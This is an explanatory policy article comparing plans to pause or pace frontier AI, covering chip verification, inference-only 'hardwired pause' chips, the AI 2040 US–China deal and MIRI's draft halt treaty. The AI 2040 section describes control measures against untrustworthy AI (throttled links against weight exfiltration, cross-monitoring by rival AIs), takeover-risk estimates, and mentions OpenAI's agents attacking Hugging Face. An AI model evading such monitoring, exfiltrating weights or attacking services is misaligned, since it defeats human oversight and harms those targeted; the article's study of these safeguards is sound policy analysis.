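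Other checks would need new hardware or software, especially those that let a rival confirm what chips are doing without seeing a company's secrets. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives the example of proving that a company is using a set of chips only for inference, and describes the field as still developing basic components and pilot systems. Scher adds that today's closed hardware and software make it hard to prove which model a chip is running. The LessWrong post *If you can't trust, then verify* explains a draft design by the researcher Cankaya for letting adversaries check what happens inside a data centre.

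Choussat and Khoja concede that such privacy-preserving technology can't yet withstand a determined state. For now, the United States and China could inspect each other's laboratories thoroughly only if each let the other see many of its companies' secrets.

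## A pause built into AI chips

Inspectors would have less to check if most AI chips could not train a frontier model in the first place. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on how to bring this about, which they call a "hardwired pause". Two Berkeley professors, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, lead the group and explained the plan to Nautilus. It has three parts:

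1. Chipmakers stop producing training-capable chips, such as those Nvidia sells to large data centres.
2. They produce inference-only chips instead, which run approved models quickly but are of little use for training new ones.
3. Data centres gradually replace most or all of their training-capable chips with the new kind.

*Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) quotes the group's starting assumption that world leaders would prefer to pause if they could be confident that others were pausing too, or that they would detect cheating soon enough. The group then asks whether a pause of at least ten years is feasible. Because it assumes that fear of the danger has already turned the race into a coordination game, it is mainly studying technical feasibility.

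### What an inference-only chip could not do

Training repeats four steps many times, and inference needs only the first:

1. The chips run the model on some data, multiplying the data by the model's weights to produce a prediction.
2. They measure the error and work backwards through the model to calculate how much each weight contributed to it.
3. They adjust the weights and store the new values.
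4. They share their results, so that all of them begin the next round with the same weights.

Frontier training needs such unusual data centres because of the fourth step. Every chip has to share its results with every other chip before the next round can start, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains, so tens of thousands of chips must work as one system.

Holliday says an inference-only chip would restrict operations that training requires. A designer could, for example, stop the chip from overwriting weights or slow its connections to other chips. Blocking the second step alone is harder because it mostly uses the same kind of multiplication as the first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that engineers could probably repurpose some existing inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, for training without much effort. It rates truly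 inference-only chips as moderately feasible and one to four years away. Some existing chips may already be unsuitable for training because they perform operations in an inflexible order.

The strictest design builds the weights of one approved model into the chip's circuits. An ordinary chip reads weights from memory, so its owner can change them or load a different model. If the weights are part of the circuit, not even someone who steals the chip can retrain the model on it. *The Age of Silicon Specialization* describes one such chip that already exists, the HC1, made by Taalas. Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen point out in Mint that few buyers want a chip tied to one model while new models appear so often. A pause would remove that drawback. But if an approved model turned out to have a dangerous flaw, the chip's owner would have to replace the chip to correct the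 weights.

A more flexible chip could check that a model was on an approved list before running it. Regulators could update the list, but the pause would depend on nobody bypassing the check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that many mechanisms that treaty proposals rely on, including enforcement built into hardware, are not yet good enough.

The main advantage of a hardwired pause over an ordinary one is that, if the agreement collapsed, companies whose training-capable chips had been replaced would have to obtain new ones before they could resume training. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests ordering companies to use all their compute for inference as a stopgap. That would be much quicker to introduce, but companies would still own the chips they needed to resume training. A treaty could also limit training runs by FLOP, as *An International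 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes, but it would have the same weakness if training-capable chips stayed in use.

### The chip supply chain

Very few companies and countries can supply what an advanced chip factory needs, so their governments could enforce much of the pause.

| What chipmakers need | Who supplies it | Governments that would have to act |
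|---|---|---|
| **Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines**, which print the finest patterns on chips | ASML, the only manufacturer | The Netherlands |
| **Precision mirrors** for those machines | Zeiss | Germany |
| **Factories** that can make AI chips | A few companies, mainly in Taiwan | Taiwan and other countries with such factories |
| **Refined rare earths** | A few countries, above all China | China and the other suppliers |
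| **High-purity quartz** | A handful of places, notably in North Carolina | The United States and the other suppliers |

ASML is the most promising place to start. One of its machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes, according to Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, so it would be hard to deliver one secretly. The LessWrong post *AI Breakout Time* adds that authorities can trace a $400 million purchase much more easily than a $40,000 one. A country that tried to build its own machines would also need advanced lasers and optics, which have complex supply chains too. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* notes that the Dutch government already requires permits to export the machines.

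But controlling new machines would not stop existing factories from making forbidden chips. The machines that print inference-only chips can also print training-capable ones, so inspectors would have to check what each factory was producing. Eichengreen and his co-authors accept that this would require strict monitoring. The campaign group PauseAI says ASML's machines have remote kill switches, mainly in case China invades Taiwan. If so, the Dutch might be able to help shut down a factory that broke the rules.

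China could weaken these controls by building its own supply chain. Fithian thinks it has come closer to this than anyone else but still has a long way to go. He says it can make the second-best type of lithography machine but needs other components from abroad. He believes intelligence agencies would probably notice a secret attempt to replace the whole chain. But if China or the United States openly refused to pause, export controls could only slow that country down, so the ten-year plan assumes that both countries agree.

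Even a Chinese government open to a pause would have reasons to hesitate. It would have to open its chip factories to inspection and perhaps give up its drive for self-sufficiency. It would still depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, though its control of rare earths would give it some leverage. A pause that began everywhere at once could also preserve the American lead for a decade, so China might demand time to catch up first.

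### Why a pause might last a decade

Fithian estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. Going well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, according to his article with Eichengreen and Holliday. A covert project would have to collect those chips and keep pretending to use them for something else, such as answering customers' questions. Fithian also says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

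This protection weakens as researchers find ways to train a model with less compute. Eichengreen and his co-authors say a pause could last "a decade or more", depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. A simple formula shows how much this matters:

chips needed after *t* months = *N* × 2^(−*t*/*h*)

Here *N* is the number of chips needed when the pause begins, and *h* is the number of months better methods take to halve the compute required. Suppose a model well beyond Astra needs ten times as much training, or about a million chips for five months. The forum post *Is a pause enforceable?* estimates that a pause can be enforced while a training run needs more than roughly 10,000 chips as powerful as an H100. The last column shows when the requirement falls to that number.

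| Compute needed halves every | Chips needed after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Falls to 10,000 chips after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8 months** | 125,000 | 5,500 | 30 | 4.4 years |
| **18 months** | 400,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 years |
| **36 months** | 630,000 | 315,000 | 100,000 | 20 years |

Carlsmith takes the eight-month estimate from Ho and colleagues. At that rate, the pause would become hard to enforce in less than five years. To last a decade, it would have to cut the pace of efficiency gains by more than half. These figures are rough. Astra's chips are more powerful than H100s, which would give inspectors somewhat longer, but *Is a pause enforceable?* also warns that concealment could make clusters larger than 10,000 chips hard to find.

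Efficiency gains would probably slow, because researchers would have far fewer chips to test ideas at scale. But the gains might not slow enough, since the study Scher cites found that many innovations take only a handful of chips to develop. Governments that wanted the full ten years might therefore have to restrict research as well as chips, which would bring back much of the inspection that the new chips were supposed to replace.

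Phasing out old chips would leave a covert project with fewer chips to use. In most other pauses, compute can keep growing, which brings a covert project closer to the frozen frontier, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) explains.

### The chips already in use

The plan is most vulnerable at the beginning, when data centres are still full of training-capable chips. Fithian proposes that governments find and register the vast majority of these chips, then verify that their owners aren't using them for training. He expects most chips to be easy to trace because companies record such expensive equipment when they buy it, sell it or write it off against tax. At $40,000 each, 10,000 chips would cost $400 million, and a company that hid them from the tax authorities would lose a large deduction.

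Tax records are less useful for tracking a government's chips, because a government has no tax bill to reduce and can buy chips through other companies. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that smuggling and legal sales could make it impossible to rule out large numbers of untracked chips. Most AI chips are in American data centres, but the number in smaller countries is growing rapidly. Suppose the world has 10 million chips capable of training AI and a census finds 99 per cent of them. The missing 100,000 would be enough to train another Astra if one country had them all, though far fewer than the million chips used for the largest run in the table.

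Governments would also have to make registered chips hard to use for training until replacements arrived. They could remove the fast connections between groups of chips, which frontier training depends on. But researchers are learning to spread a training run across separate sites, which would make that measure less effective and help anyone with many small, untracked clusters.

Fithian concedes that the verification tools are still being developed and will take time to become reliable, but he argues that imperfect tools may be enough because a cheater would have to hide an enormous operation. This argument is fairly convincing for the first few years, when a training run beyond Astra would need hundreds of thousands of chips. It would weaken if the phase-out took a long time, because efficiency gains would make the remaining chips more useful to a cheater every year. Eichengreen and his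 co-authors agree that countries might abandon the pause if the census was not comprehensive enough.

### Progress without a giant training run

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday want to prevent training at the frontier. They accept that nobody may be able to detect a small model being trained on a single computer, and their plan does not depend on doing so. The distinction between small-scale and frontier training is less reliable for post-training, because someone could use a few hidden chips to improve a model that someone else has already trained.

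Inference-only chips could even do part of the training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and then learns from the successful ones, and the attempts use only inference. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes using more inference to serve customers from using it in a company's training programme. If the attempts took 90 per cent of a training run's compute, a cheater could run them on inference-only chips and would need hidden training-capable chips for only the remaining tenth.

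This would work better on chips that could load any model, because they could run each new version of a model as it learned. A chip with fixed weights could only keep producing attempts from the old model, which might still help to train another model by distillation but would be less useful for going beyond the old one. Requiring fixed weights would therefore be much safer than a general ban on training hardware.

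People could also improve a model's results without changing the model. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how repeated attempts, longer reasoning and better software tools can raise a model trained with relatively little compute to frontier performance. If a model solves a problem one time in ten and a computer can check the answer, 20 independent attempts give it an 88 per cent chance of success. Repetition helps much less when nobody can check the answer, or when the model has almost no chance of finding it. Fast inference-only chips would make this kind of progress cheaper.

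Holliday argues that such chips would still block the most worrying form of recursive self-improvement, because an AI system could not use them to train its successor. But it could use them to design better training methods and pass those methods to a covert project. The approved list would have to exclude models that were too good at AI research, or inspectors would have to monitor what those models did.

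### The cost and who would bear it

Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue that a pause would let countries keep the benefits of using AI while avoiding the disruption that further training might cause, but they don't estimate its economic cost. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, expects a pause in training to slow AI companies' growth only a little because they could keep selling current models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026).

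A ten-year pause would have bigger drawbacks than a short one. Data centres would have to buy new chips, though a company loses little by replacing chips that are already near the end of their useful life. Everyone would also give up whatever better models could have achieved in medicine, science and business, and Bostrom's objection to delay applies to this loss.

Some chip companies would lose more than others. When AI executives called for a slowdown in September, shares in Nvidia fell 3 per cent in a day, AMD 4 per cent and Intel 6 per cent. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed the fears of disaster as unfounded. Nvidia has a lot to lose, because its strength in connecting thousands of chips matters most for training. But chip factories and ASML might keep much of their business, because somebody would have to make the replacement chips.

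The pause could also protect today's leading AI companies from competition. David Bellamy, whose institute builds open-source AI, says in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that whoever had the best model when an industry-wide freeze began would dominate the market. Building approved models into chips could make that advantage harder to overcome. Eichengreen and his co-authors acknowledge the danger of "privileged monopolists" and want regulation to stop these companies from exploiting their position.

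They would also allow some training in internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. This would partly address Carlsmith's concern that a pause should leave room for safety research on real systems. But the preserves would also concentrate much of the world's remaining training capacity at a few sites, which a government might be tempted to seize if the agreement failed.

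The three authors respond to the worry that governments would cheat by arguing that the United States and China would deal with each other repeatedly. A country that broke the agreement might gain at first but lose more later if the race resumed. They also cite the history of limiting nuclear weapons as a reason to try. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* draws the opposite lesson from that history, because four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. It credits American power, more than the treaty, with stopping others. This criticism is weaker against a hardwired pause than against a promise not to build dangerous AI, because the pause would also withhold the equipment needed to build it.

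The American government was not willing to pause when the group published its plan. According to the Center for American Progress, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on 8 September that "we can't pause" because China would not. Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part of the plan but could change quickly if AI-enabled cyberattacks began to cripple critical infrastructure.

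## The AI 2040 plan for a US–China agreement

In July 2026, Thomas Larsen, Ryan Greenblatt, Daniel Kokotajlo and three colleagues published the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. They wrote it as a year-by-year story because they think a detailed story exposes weaknesses that a list of policies can hide. The plan would postpone superintelligence for about a decade. AI would keep improving for the first half of that time, in public and at a pace that the United States and China set together, whereas a hardwired pause would hold AI near its present level for a decade.

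*AI 2040* is a recommendation. The AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In *AI 2040*, the group assumes that governments adopt its policies and tries to predict what would follow. On its blog, it calls the result "the least bad plan we currently know of".

### The timetable

Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, sets out the main events:

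| Year | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| **2027** | Congress passes a transparency law for AI companies, which changes little |
| **2028** | AI dominates the US presidential election |
| **2029** | The president proposes a deal and China accepts. Both countries declare their compute and stop new training |
| **2030** | Training resumes under shared rules |
| **2030–2035** | AI improves gradually under a rising capability ceiling |
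| **2035** | AI matches top human experts in every field, and the ceiling stops rising |
| **2040** | A cautious move to superintelligence begins |

In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in about 2030 without the deal. Kokotajlo thinks even that is rather late. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, his median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. If he is right, there is about an even chance that AI research would be fully automated before the 2029 deal. The two governments would then have to agree sooner than they do in the scenario, or restrain AI systems that were already doing all the research.

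The end date is flexible too, and the pause continues if alignment is still unsolved in 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that humanity should wait until 2100 if its AI advisers say they need that long. By then, however, governments would have given AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons, so that no human could start a war or seize power. The plan therefore requires people to trust AI with enormous power before superintelligence exists.

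### Counting the chips

The first year relies on crude checks that both countries could start quickly:

1. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers publish what they have bought and sold. The first declarations cover companies that have bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100 chips. Within a year, they cover any company with more than 0.001 per cent of the world's compute.
2. Each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres and chip factories. Analysts look for missing chips in the lists and in satellite images.
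3. New training stops. Companies go on running existing models while engineers fit devices that can confirm nobody is training a new one.
4. Other countries join, forming a body called the Consortium.
5. New chips go only to licensed data centres that both countries can inspect, and training resumes there in 2030.

AI 2040 expects its plan to account for about 99 per cent of AI compute. 80,000 Hours reports that the first verification devices would cost less than $10 billion, and that later ones would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the price of a new data centre. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to prepare, so the deal has to begin with a pause and inspectors.

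Afterwards there would be two kinds of data centre. Inference centres would serve customers, and slow connections between their chips would make them very inefficient for training. Training centres would have inspectors from several countries and publish a record of everything they did.

### Public research and many developers

AI 2040 calls the second arrangement total research transparency. Companies would publish each model's design, how they trained it and how they tried to align it, but not the weights of advanced models.

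On a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo ranked loss of control first and concentration of power second among the problems the plan is meant to solve, ahead of a third world war, mass unemployment and bioterrorism. Publication would help with loss of control because scientists everywhere could look for dangerous training methods and debate the causes of accidents. A regulator, by contrast, has a small staff, may lack expertise and may be open to influence from the companies it supervises. Public records would also show whether the regulator treated similar companies differently.

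Publication helps guard against concentrated power because a company could no longer hide the goals it had trained its AI to pursue. Kokotajlo imagines a chatbot with 100 million American users that secretly favours its owner's preferred candidate. Each conversation might shift a user's opinion only slightly, but the combined effect could decide an election.

Whole-Lab Inspection would reveal a company's secrets only to a rival's inspectors, while AI 2040 would leave few research secrets to steal. AI 2040 would therefore remove one obstacle to inspection, the risk of theft, but create another, because American companies would have to give away the methods behind their lead.

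Under the plan, methods would be public and progress slow, so dozens of companies in many countries could catch up. AI 2040 presents this as a benefit. Kokotajlo thinks ten leading companies in one country could still become a monopoly, because their government could nationalise them all. Hamamoto reports that the United States would get 35 per cent of the world's compute and robots, China 20 per cent and everyone else 45 per cent.

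Having dozens of frontier developers seems to conflict with the idea that agreement gets harder as more rivals join. AI 2040 argues that a few governments would still control the chip supply, and that no developer could gain much of a lead from a discovery it had to publish. That is plausible while the inspections work, but if they failed, many more countries would know how to build a frontier model than do today.

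### Growth under the ceiling

From 2030 to 2035, the United States and China would raise the capability ceiling together. The Consortium would prefer progress to come from bigger training runs rather than better algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre but can't remove an algorithm from public knowledge. Publicly released models would have to be bad at AI research, a limit Scher also suggested.

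The rules would still allow AI to transform the economy. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In the story, the US economy grows by about 50 per cent in 2032, and by 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work. Fees for using compute and robots pay for a "citizen's dividend", which starts at $45,000 a year for each American adult. People in other countries get an average of $1,200, which the authors call a concession to political reality.

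The promise of growth answers part of Bostrom's objection to delay, because much of the medical progress he fears losing would still happen. It also gives voters a reason to support the deal. But Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubts that any realistic scenario includes 50 per cent growth in one year. AI 2040 also describes the figure as uncertain, though it expresses confidence that AI will transform the economy. The ceiling and the inspections would work as well with slower growth, but there would be less new wealth to pay for lost wages and keep countries in the agreement.

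AI systems at the level of top experts might not be trustworthy, so the plan relies on "control", meaning measures that stop an AI from doing serious harm even if it tries to. Connections out of the data centres would be so slow that copying a model's weights through them would take decades. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch each model and report suspicious behaviour to people.

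Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence, which is why the ceiling stops rising in 2035. Vast numbers of expert-level AIs would then work on alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking 100 times as fast as a person, could do so in a few years. The AIs' honesty matters a great deal because people would first have to use imperfectly aligned systems to make trustworthy ones.

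### Destroying the new compute

All this growth needs a huge number of chips, which would be dangerous if the agreement collapsed and the race resumed. In the story, the world's compute grows more than 200-fold between 2029 and 2034. Tom Davidson calls this stored-up compute "dry tinder", as Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains. On Lawfare, Kokotajlo guessed that ten times as much compute would make AI research about three times as fast. At that rate, 100 times as much would make it about ten times as fast, and a race that would have taken a year before the deal would take five weeks. If each tenfold increase in compute instead made research six times as fast, a figure Larsen and his colleagues have used elsewhere, the race would take ten days.

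AI 2040 proposes mutually assured compute destruction. New data centres would contain self-destruct switches that both the United States and China could use. If the agreement broke down, either country could destroy the compute built since the agreement began, returning both to roughly where they started. Anyone who used a switch would have to expect retaliation, and Kokotajlo thinks the economic damage would deter both countries from using the switches in peacetime.

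The plan includes a cruder backup in case someone sabotages the switches. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. If relations collapsed, each country could easily seize the other's sites, so the owners would destroy their chips first. Kokotajlo hopes this would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at data centres inside a rival's borders.

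A LessWrong post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, and its author's replies in the comments raise three objections. First, a country whose economy depended less on AI might destroy everyone's compute to gain an advantage. Second, an unstable leader might use the switch for some unrelated reason. Third, experts would probably disagree about whether a rival had begun a dangerous burst of AI development, whereas nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch.

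Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the rest of the plan could go ahead without compute destruction, though at greater risk. That would help if a country refused the switches, but it wouldn't make the warning signal any clearer. The two governments could agree in advance on some triggers, such as expelling inspectors or disabling a monitoring device, which are much easier to observe than a breakthrough in AI research.

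### What would have to go right politically

The story depends on an American president who believes that superintelligence is close, considers an uncontrolled race too dangerous and decides that a deal with China is the solution. A reader commented on the AI Futures Project's blog that a politician could easily miss the connection between the danger of a race and a deal with China, since most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues. The reader also thinks a frightened president might nationalise the AI companies instead.

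The president would then have to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. AI 2040 acknowledges how hard that would be. In one of its alternative stories, talks fail because China insists on checking compliance itself and Washington refuses to admit Chinese inspectors. The countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment would also have to cooperate, and American companies would have to publish their research.

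China would have to conclude that an agreed pace was better than racing. AI 2040 argues that it would, partly because China shares American worries about social disruption and loss of control. The plan also argues that because China is behind, enforced parity would be better for it than the United States reaching superintelligence first.

*Is it Actually a Deal?* questions whether Chinese leaders would see things that way. The United States may be about eight months ahead in AI, but China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and many other technologies. Its leaders might expect to catch up, or doubt that a lead of a few months could be decisive. One of the plan's authors replied in the comments that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That may be true, but both countries must want a deal at the same time. Fear of losing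 control of AI could motivate both at once, unlike fear of losing the race, which shifts from one country to the other as their positions change.

### What the authors think of its chances

In a supplement to the plan, Eli Lifland, one of its authors, compares it with the main alternatives. Hamamoto gives his estimates of what each would achieve, along with the range of probabilities that five of the authors put on each one happening:

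| What the United States does | Time from automated coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Makes a verified deal with China** | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| **Sabotages China's AI programme** | 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| **Regulates its own companies** | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| **Leaves it to the leading company to slow down** | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
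| **Races at close to full speed** | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

AI 2040 also considers an indefinite halt and says this might turn out better than its own plan. Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that the deal is much safer than the alternatives in the table.

80,000 Hours gives a higher range of 5 to 20 per cent for the plan "or something like it". Kokotajlo was already one of the more hopeful authors, and he became more hopeful after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. On Lawfare, the host, Kevin Frazier, said that Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for the deal from 15 to 18 per cent and cut his estimate for a full-speed race from 30 to 20 per cent. On these figures, the deal gained three percentage points and other outcomes gained seven. Kokotajlo said he was also encouraged by the AI employees' statement on pacing the frontier and by OpenAI's and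 Anthropic's support for it.

Even a successful deal would leave a lot of danger. Individual authors put the risk of a takeover under the deal at 19 to 30 per cent, above the 7 per cent that Greenblatt gave for his own Plan A in 2025. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent. These figures measure slightly different things, but people who favour the same policy also disagree considerably about the danger.

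Kokotajlo's bigger change of mind is about the order of events. He regrets that almost nothing important happens in the story before the deal with China. He now favours a domestic-first plan, partly because there is already public demand for regulation. In August, the AI Futures Project published tentative ideas for such a plan. Hamamoto reports that one of them would require companies to spend 70 per cent of their compute on serving customers and 25 per cent on transparent safety work.

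That would leave 5 per cent for everything else. Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September that leading companies spend around half their compute on AI research. The rule would cut such a company's compute for capability research roughly tenfold. Another idea is to let companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old, which is three times the longest initial wait in Amodei's proposal.

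### Ngo on selective optimism

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, criticised the plan in "Selective optimism". According to Kokotajlo's summary on Lawfare, Ngo thinks the plan has unintentionally strengthened a harmful belief that the United States and China are in a race. Unlike the winner of an ordinary race, a country that builds a superintelligence it can't control loses along with everyone else. Ngo would therefore challenge the idea of a race more directly.

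Kokotajlo replied that he and his colleagues were trying to start from Washington policymakers' current views, but conceded that Ngo might be right. Both approaches are useful. A president who already fears losing control has little to gain from winning, as in the example of the two developers when the harm from the danger rises to 30. One who doesn't will want to know how the United States can slow down without being overtaken, which the plan explains. But a government that signs mainly to avoid defeat may leave the agreement as soon as it expects to win.

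"Selective optimism" also fits a wider complaint, that AI 2040 assumes AI companies will behave recklessly but governments wisely. Alexander acknowledges on Astral Codex Ten that America "makes only good choices" in the story, while other countries follow their own interests and sometimes try to thwart it. He defends this by calling the plan a floor, meaning that anyone with a different policy should be able to explain where it leads and whether the result would be better.

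That is a fair challenge to people who criticise the plan without offering an alternative. But it makes plans hard to compare, because exceptionally wise leaders would improve almost any plan. A good test would assume the same mediocre leaders for every plan and see which would still work despite their mistakes.

### Who decides what is safe

In *Total research transparency would be nice*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls research transparency the plan's "beating heart". She writes that the idea is old and simple, but that the plan specifies many of the details. She considers the plan the most comprehensive vision of how things could go really well even if alignment is very hard and superintelligence would otherwise arrive within a few years. She also sees transparency as the main way the participants decide what the rules should be.

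If she is right, a lot depends on what happens after companies publish their research. In the story, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with continual learning, which would let a model acquire new abilities while people use it. Chinese regulators think this is safe, but American regulators disagree. The dispute reaches the US president and Xi Jinping, who bargain, threaten and shout at each other until both countries ban the technique. Over time, the Consortium bans whatever most countries, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe.

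*Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that this is hardly a procedure. International agreements usually narrow the range of possible disputes and provide a way to settle them. Under this one, two countries could cripple each other's economies and would have no agreed way to settle an argument before it led to destruction. The critic doubts that negotiators could easily add the missing rules, because China and the United States would each reject a system that let the other win.

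The plan's author replied that he and his colleagues had debated how much structure to include and would welcome suggestions for improvement. He also argued that even without a better design, public research and compute destruction would improve on the present situation. This second point is reasonable when the plan is compared with an unrestrained race. It is less helpful to a government deciding whether to sign, which would want to know how it could lose a dispute and what would happen if it did.

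A related objection is that inspectors can count chips but can't verify leaders' conduct. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* praises the plan for not assuming good faith and for making cheating visible and costly. But it argues that verification only produces evidence, which leaders could explain away. A president might ignore a breach to protect a trade deal, or exaggerate a minor one to win an election.

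Public research offers some protection because journalists, scientists and other governments could see evidence that a leader wanted to hide, but it can't make anyone act on that evidence. Every agreement in which governments judge violations by their rivals has this weakness. Automatic penalties would reduce it, but they would also leave less room for judgement when the evidence was ambiguous.

Another drawback of publishing research is that it can't be undone. AI 2040 aims to let governments reverse progress in AI, and they could do this for compute by destroying chips. But a published training method would still be available after the agreement collapsed. It could also help covert projects while the agreement held, and AI 2040 acknowledges in the continual-learning episode that such a discovery would be "a huge gift" to them.

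### Privacy

Although the plan is supposed to keep customers' conversations private, *Is it Actually a Deal?* warns that it would make mass surveillance easy. Most AI use would take place in data centres where governments had physical access to the traffic. The plan also limits how much compute companies could run with a guarantee that they would keep no record of conversations. The worldwide limit is 100,000 H100-equivalents with a full guarantee, 100 million with a partial one and 100 billion with none. If companies used all three allowances, only about a millionth of the compute would have the full guarantee.

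In reply, the plan's author said that it would still work reasonably well with a much larger private share and without its ban on publishing the weights of advanced models. He also argued that surveillance would be worse if a few companies or one government controlled all the best AI. A second critic in the comments asked why governments that had agreed to monitor everything would keep the privacy protections. The protections would be safer if the agreement required independent inspectors to check them, just as other inspectors would check for hidden training.

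### Limiting compute instead of research

The plan lets compute grow quickly while trying to hold back dangerous research. As further work, Larsen suggests exploring a version that instead limits AI mainly by limiting compute. He thinks this would be easier to enforce and would leave less unused compute for a sudden race if the agreement failed.

Regulators can count chips more reliably than they can judge whether a new training method is safe. A limit on compute would spare the Consortium many disputes like the one over continual learning. It would also reduce the need for self-destruct switches, which are among the hardest parts of the plan for a government to accept.

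The drawback is that research would continue. If the compute needed for the same result halves every eight months, the rate Carlsmith cites, a fixed stock of chips could do the work of eight times as many after two years. Kokotajlo guesses that a tenfold cut in compute would make research three times slower, in which case the same gain would take about six years. Governments would eventually have to lower the limit or restrict research as well.

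There would also be fewer AI systems to cure diseases, fund the citizen's dividend and work on alignment. A secret stock of chips would be a larger share of the world's total, making a covert project more threatening. Larsen's alternative would simplify the inspectors' work, but it would give up much of the growth meant to make the original plan attractive to voters and governments.

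## An international halt

Unlike AI 2040, which would let AI keep improving under a rising ceiling, a halt would stop the improvement with no set date to resume. The most detailed plan for a halt comes from MIRI, a non-profit in Berkeley. Two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction.

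### Calls for a ban

Support for a ban extends well beyond MIRI. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a conditional ban on superintelligence. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. In 2023, hundreds of prominent people had signed a milder statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war.

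The 2025 signatories did not explain how governments would define or enforce a ban. The bill from Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders would make a ban permanent, but only in the United States.

### The draft agreement

In November 2025 Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty of 15 articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections and adjust the technical limits.

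The draft has five main parts:

1. Governments ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission.
2. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a registered and monitored facility. Owners keep their chips and can go on running existing models. Inspectors track new chips from the factory onwards.
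3. Governments restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, help people train it outside monitored sites, or improve AI chips. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery, stays legal.
4. Members share intelligence, offer asylum to whistleblowers and can request inspections of suspicious sites. The host country must admit the inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval.
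5. Members normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to countries outside the coalition. Any country that pursues superintelligence faces sanctions and, as a last resort, force.

MIRI's researchers want a worldwide halt because a smaller one would not last. They estimate that a pause by the US alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A halt by only the US and China would probably last a couple of years.

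A serious gap in the inspection rules is that the United States and China could each veto inspections of suspicious sites on their own territory, because the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus. Both countries could still use spies and satellites, and both would have inspectors at registered sites. But either could keep inspectors out of the kind of secret site that the other fears it might have.

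Registering the chips would also take time. Governments would monitor clusters of more than 10,000 H100s from the first day, those with more than 1,000 by day 10, and those with more than 100 by day 100. MIRI's researchers expect the smallest clusters to take two years, although their treaty text allows only 120 days for all clusters. They estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

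### What would become illegal

Many models that people already use took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, so developers could not train new ones on the same scale.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | A new run of this size |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3** (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | Needs approval |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | 3 × 10^24 | Banned, at 3 times the limit |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 4 × 10^24 | Banned, at 4 times the limit |
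| **gpt-oss-120B**, an OpenAI model with public weights | 5 × 10^24 | Banned, at 5 times the limit |
| **Largest runs of 2025** | Over 10^26 | Banned, at over 100 times the limit |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | Roughly 10^27 | Banned, at roughly 1,000 times the limit |

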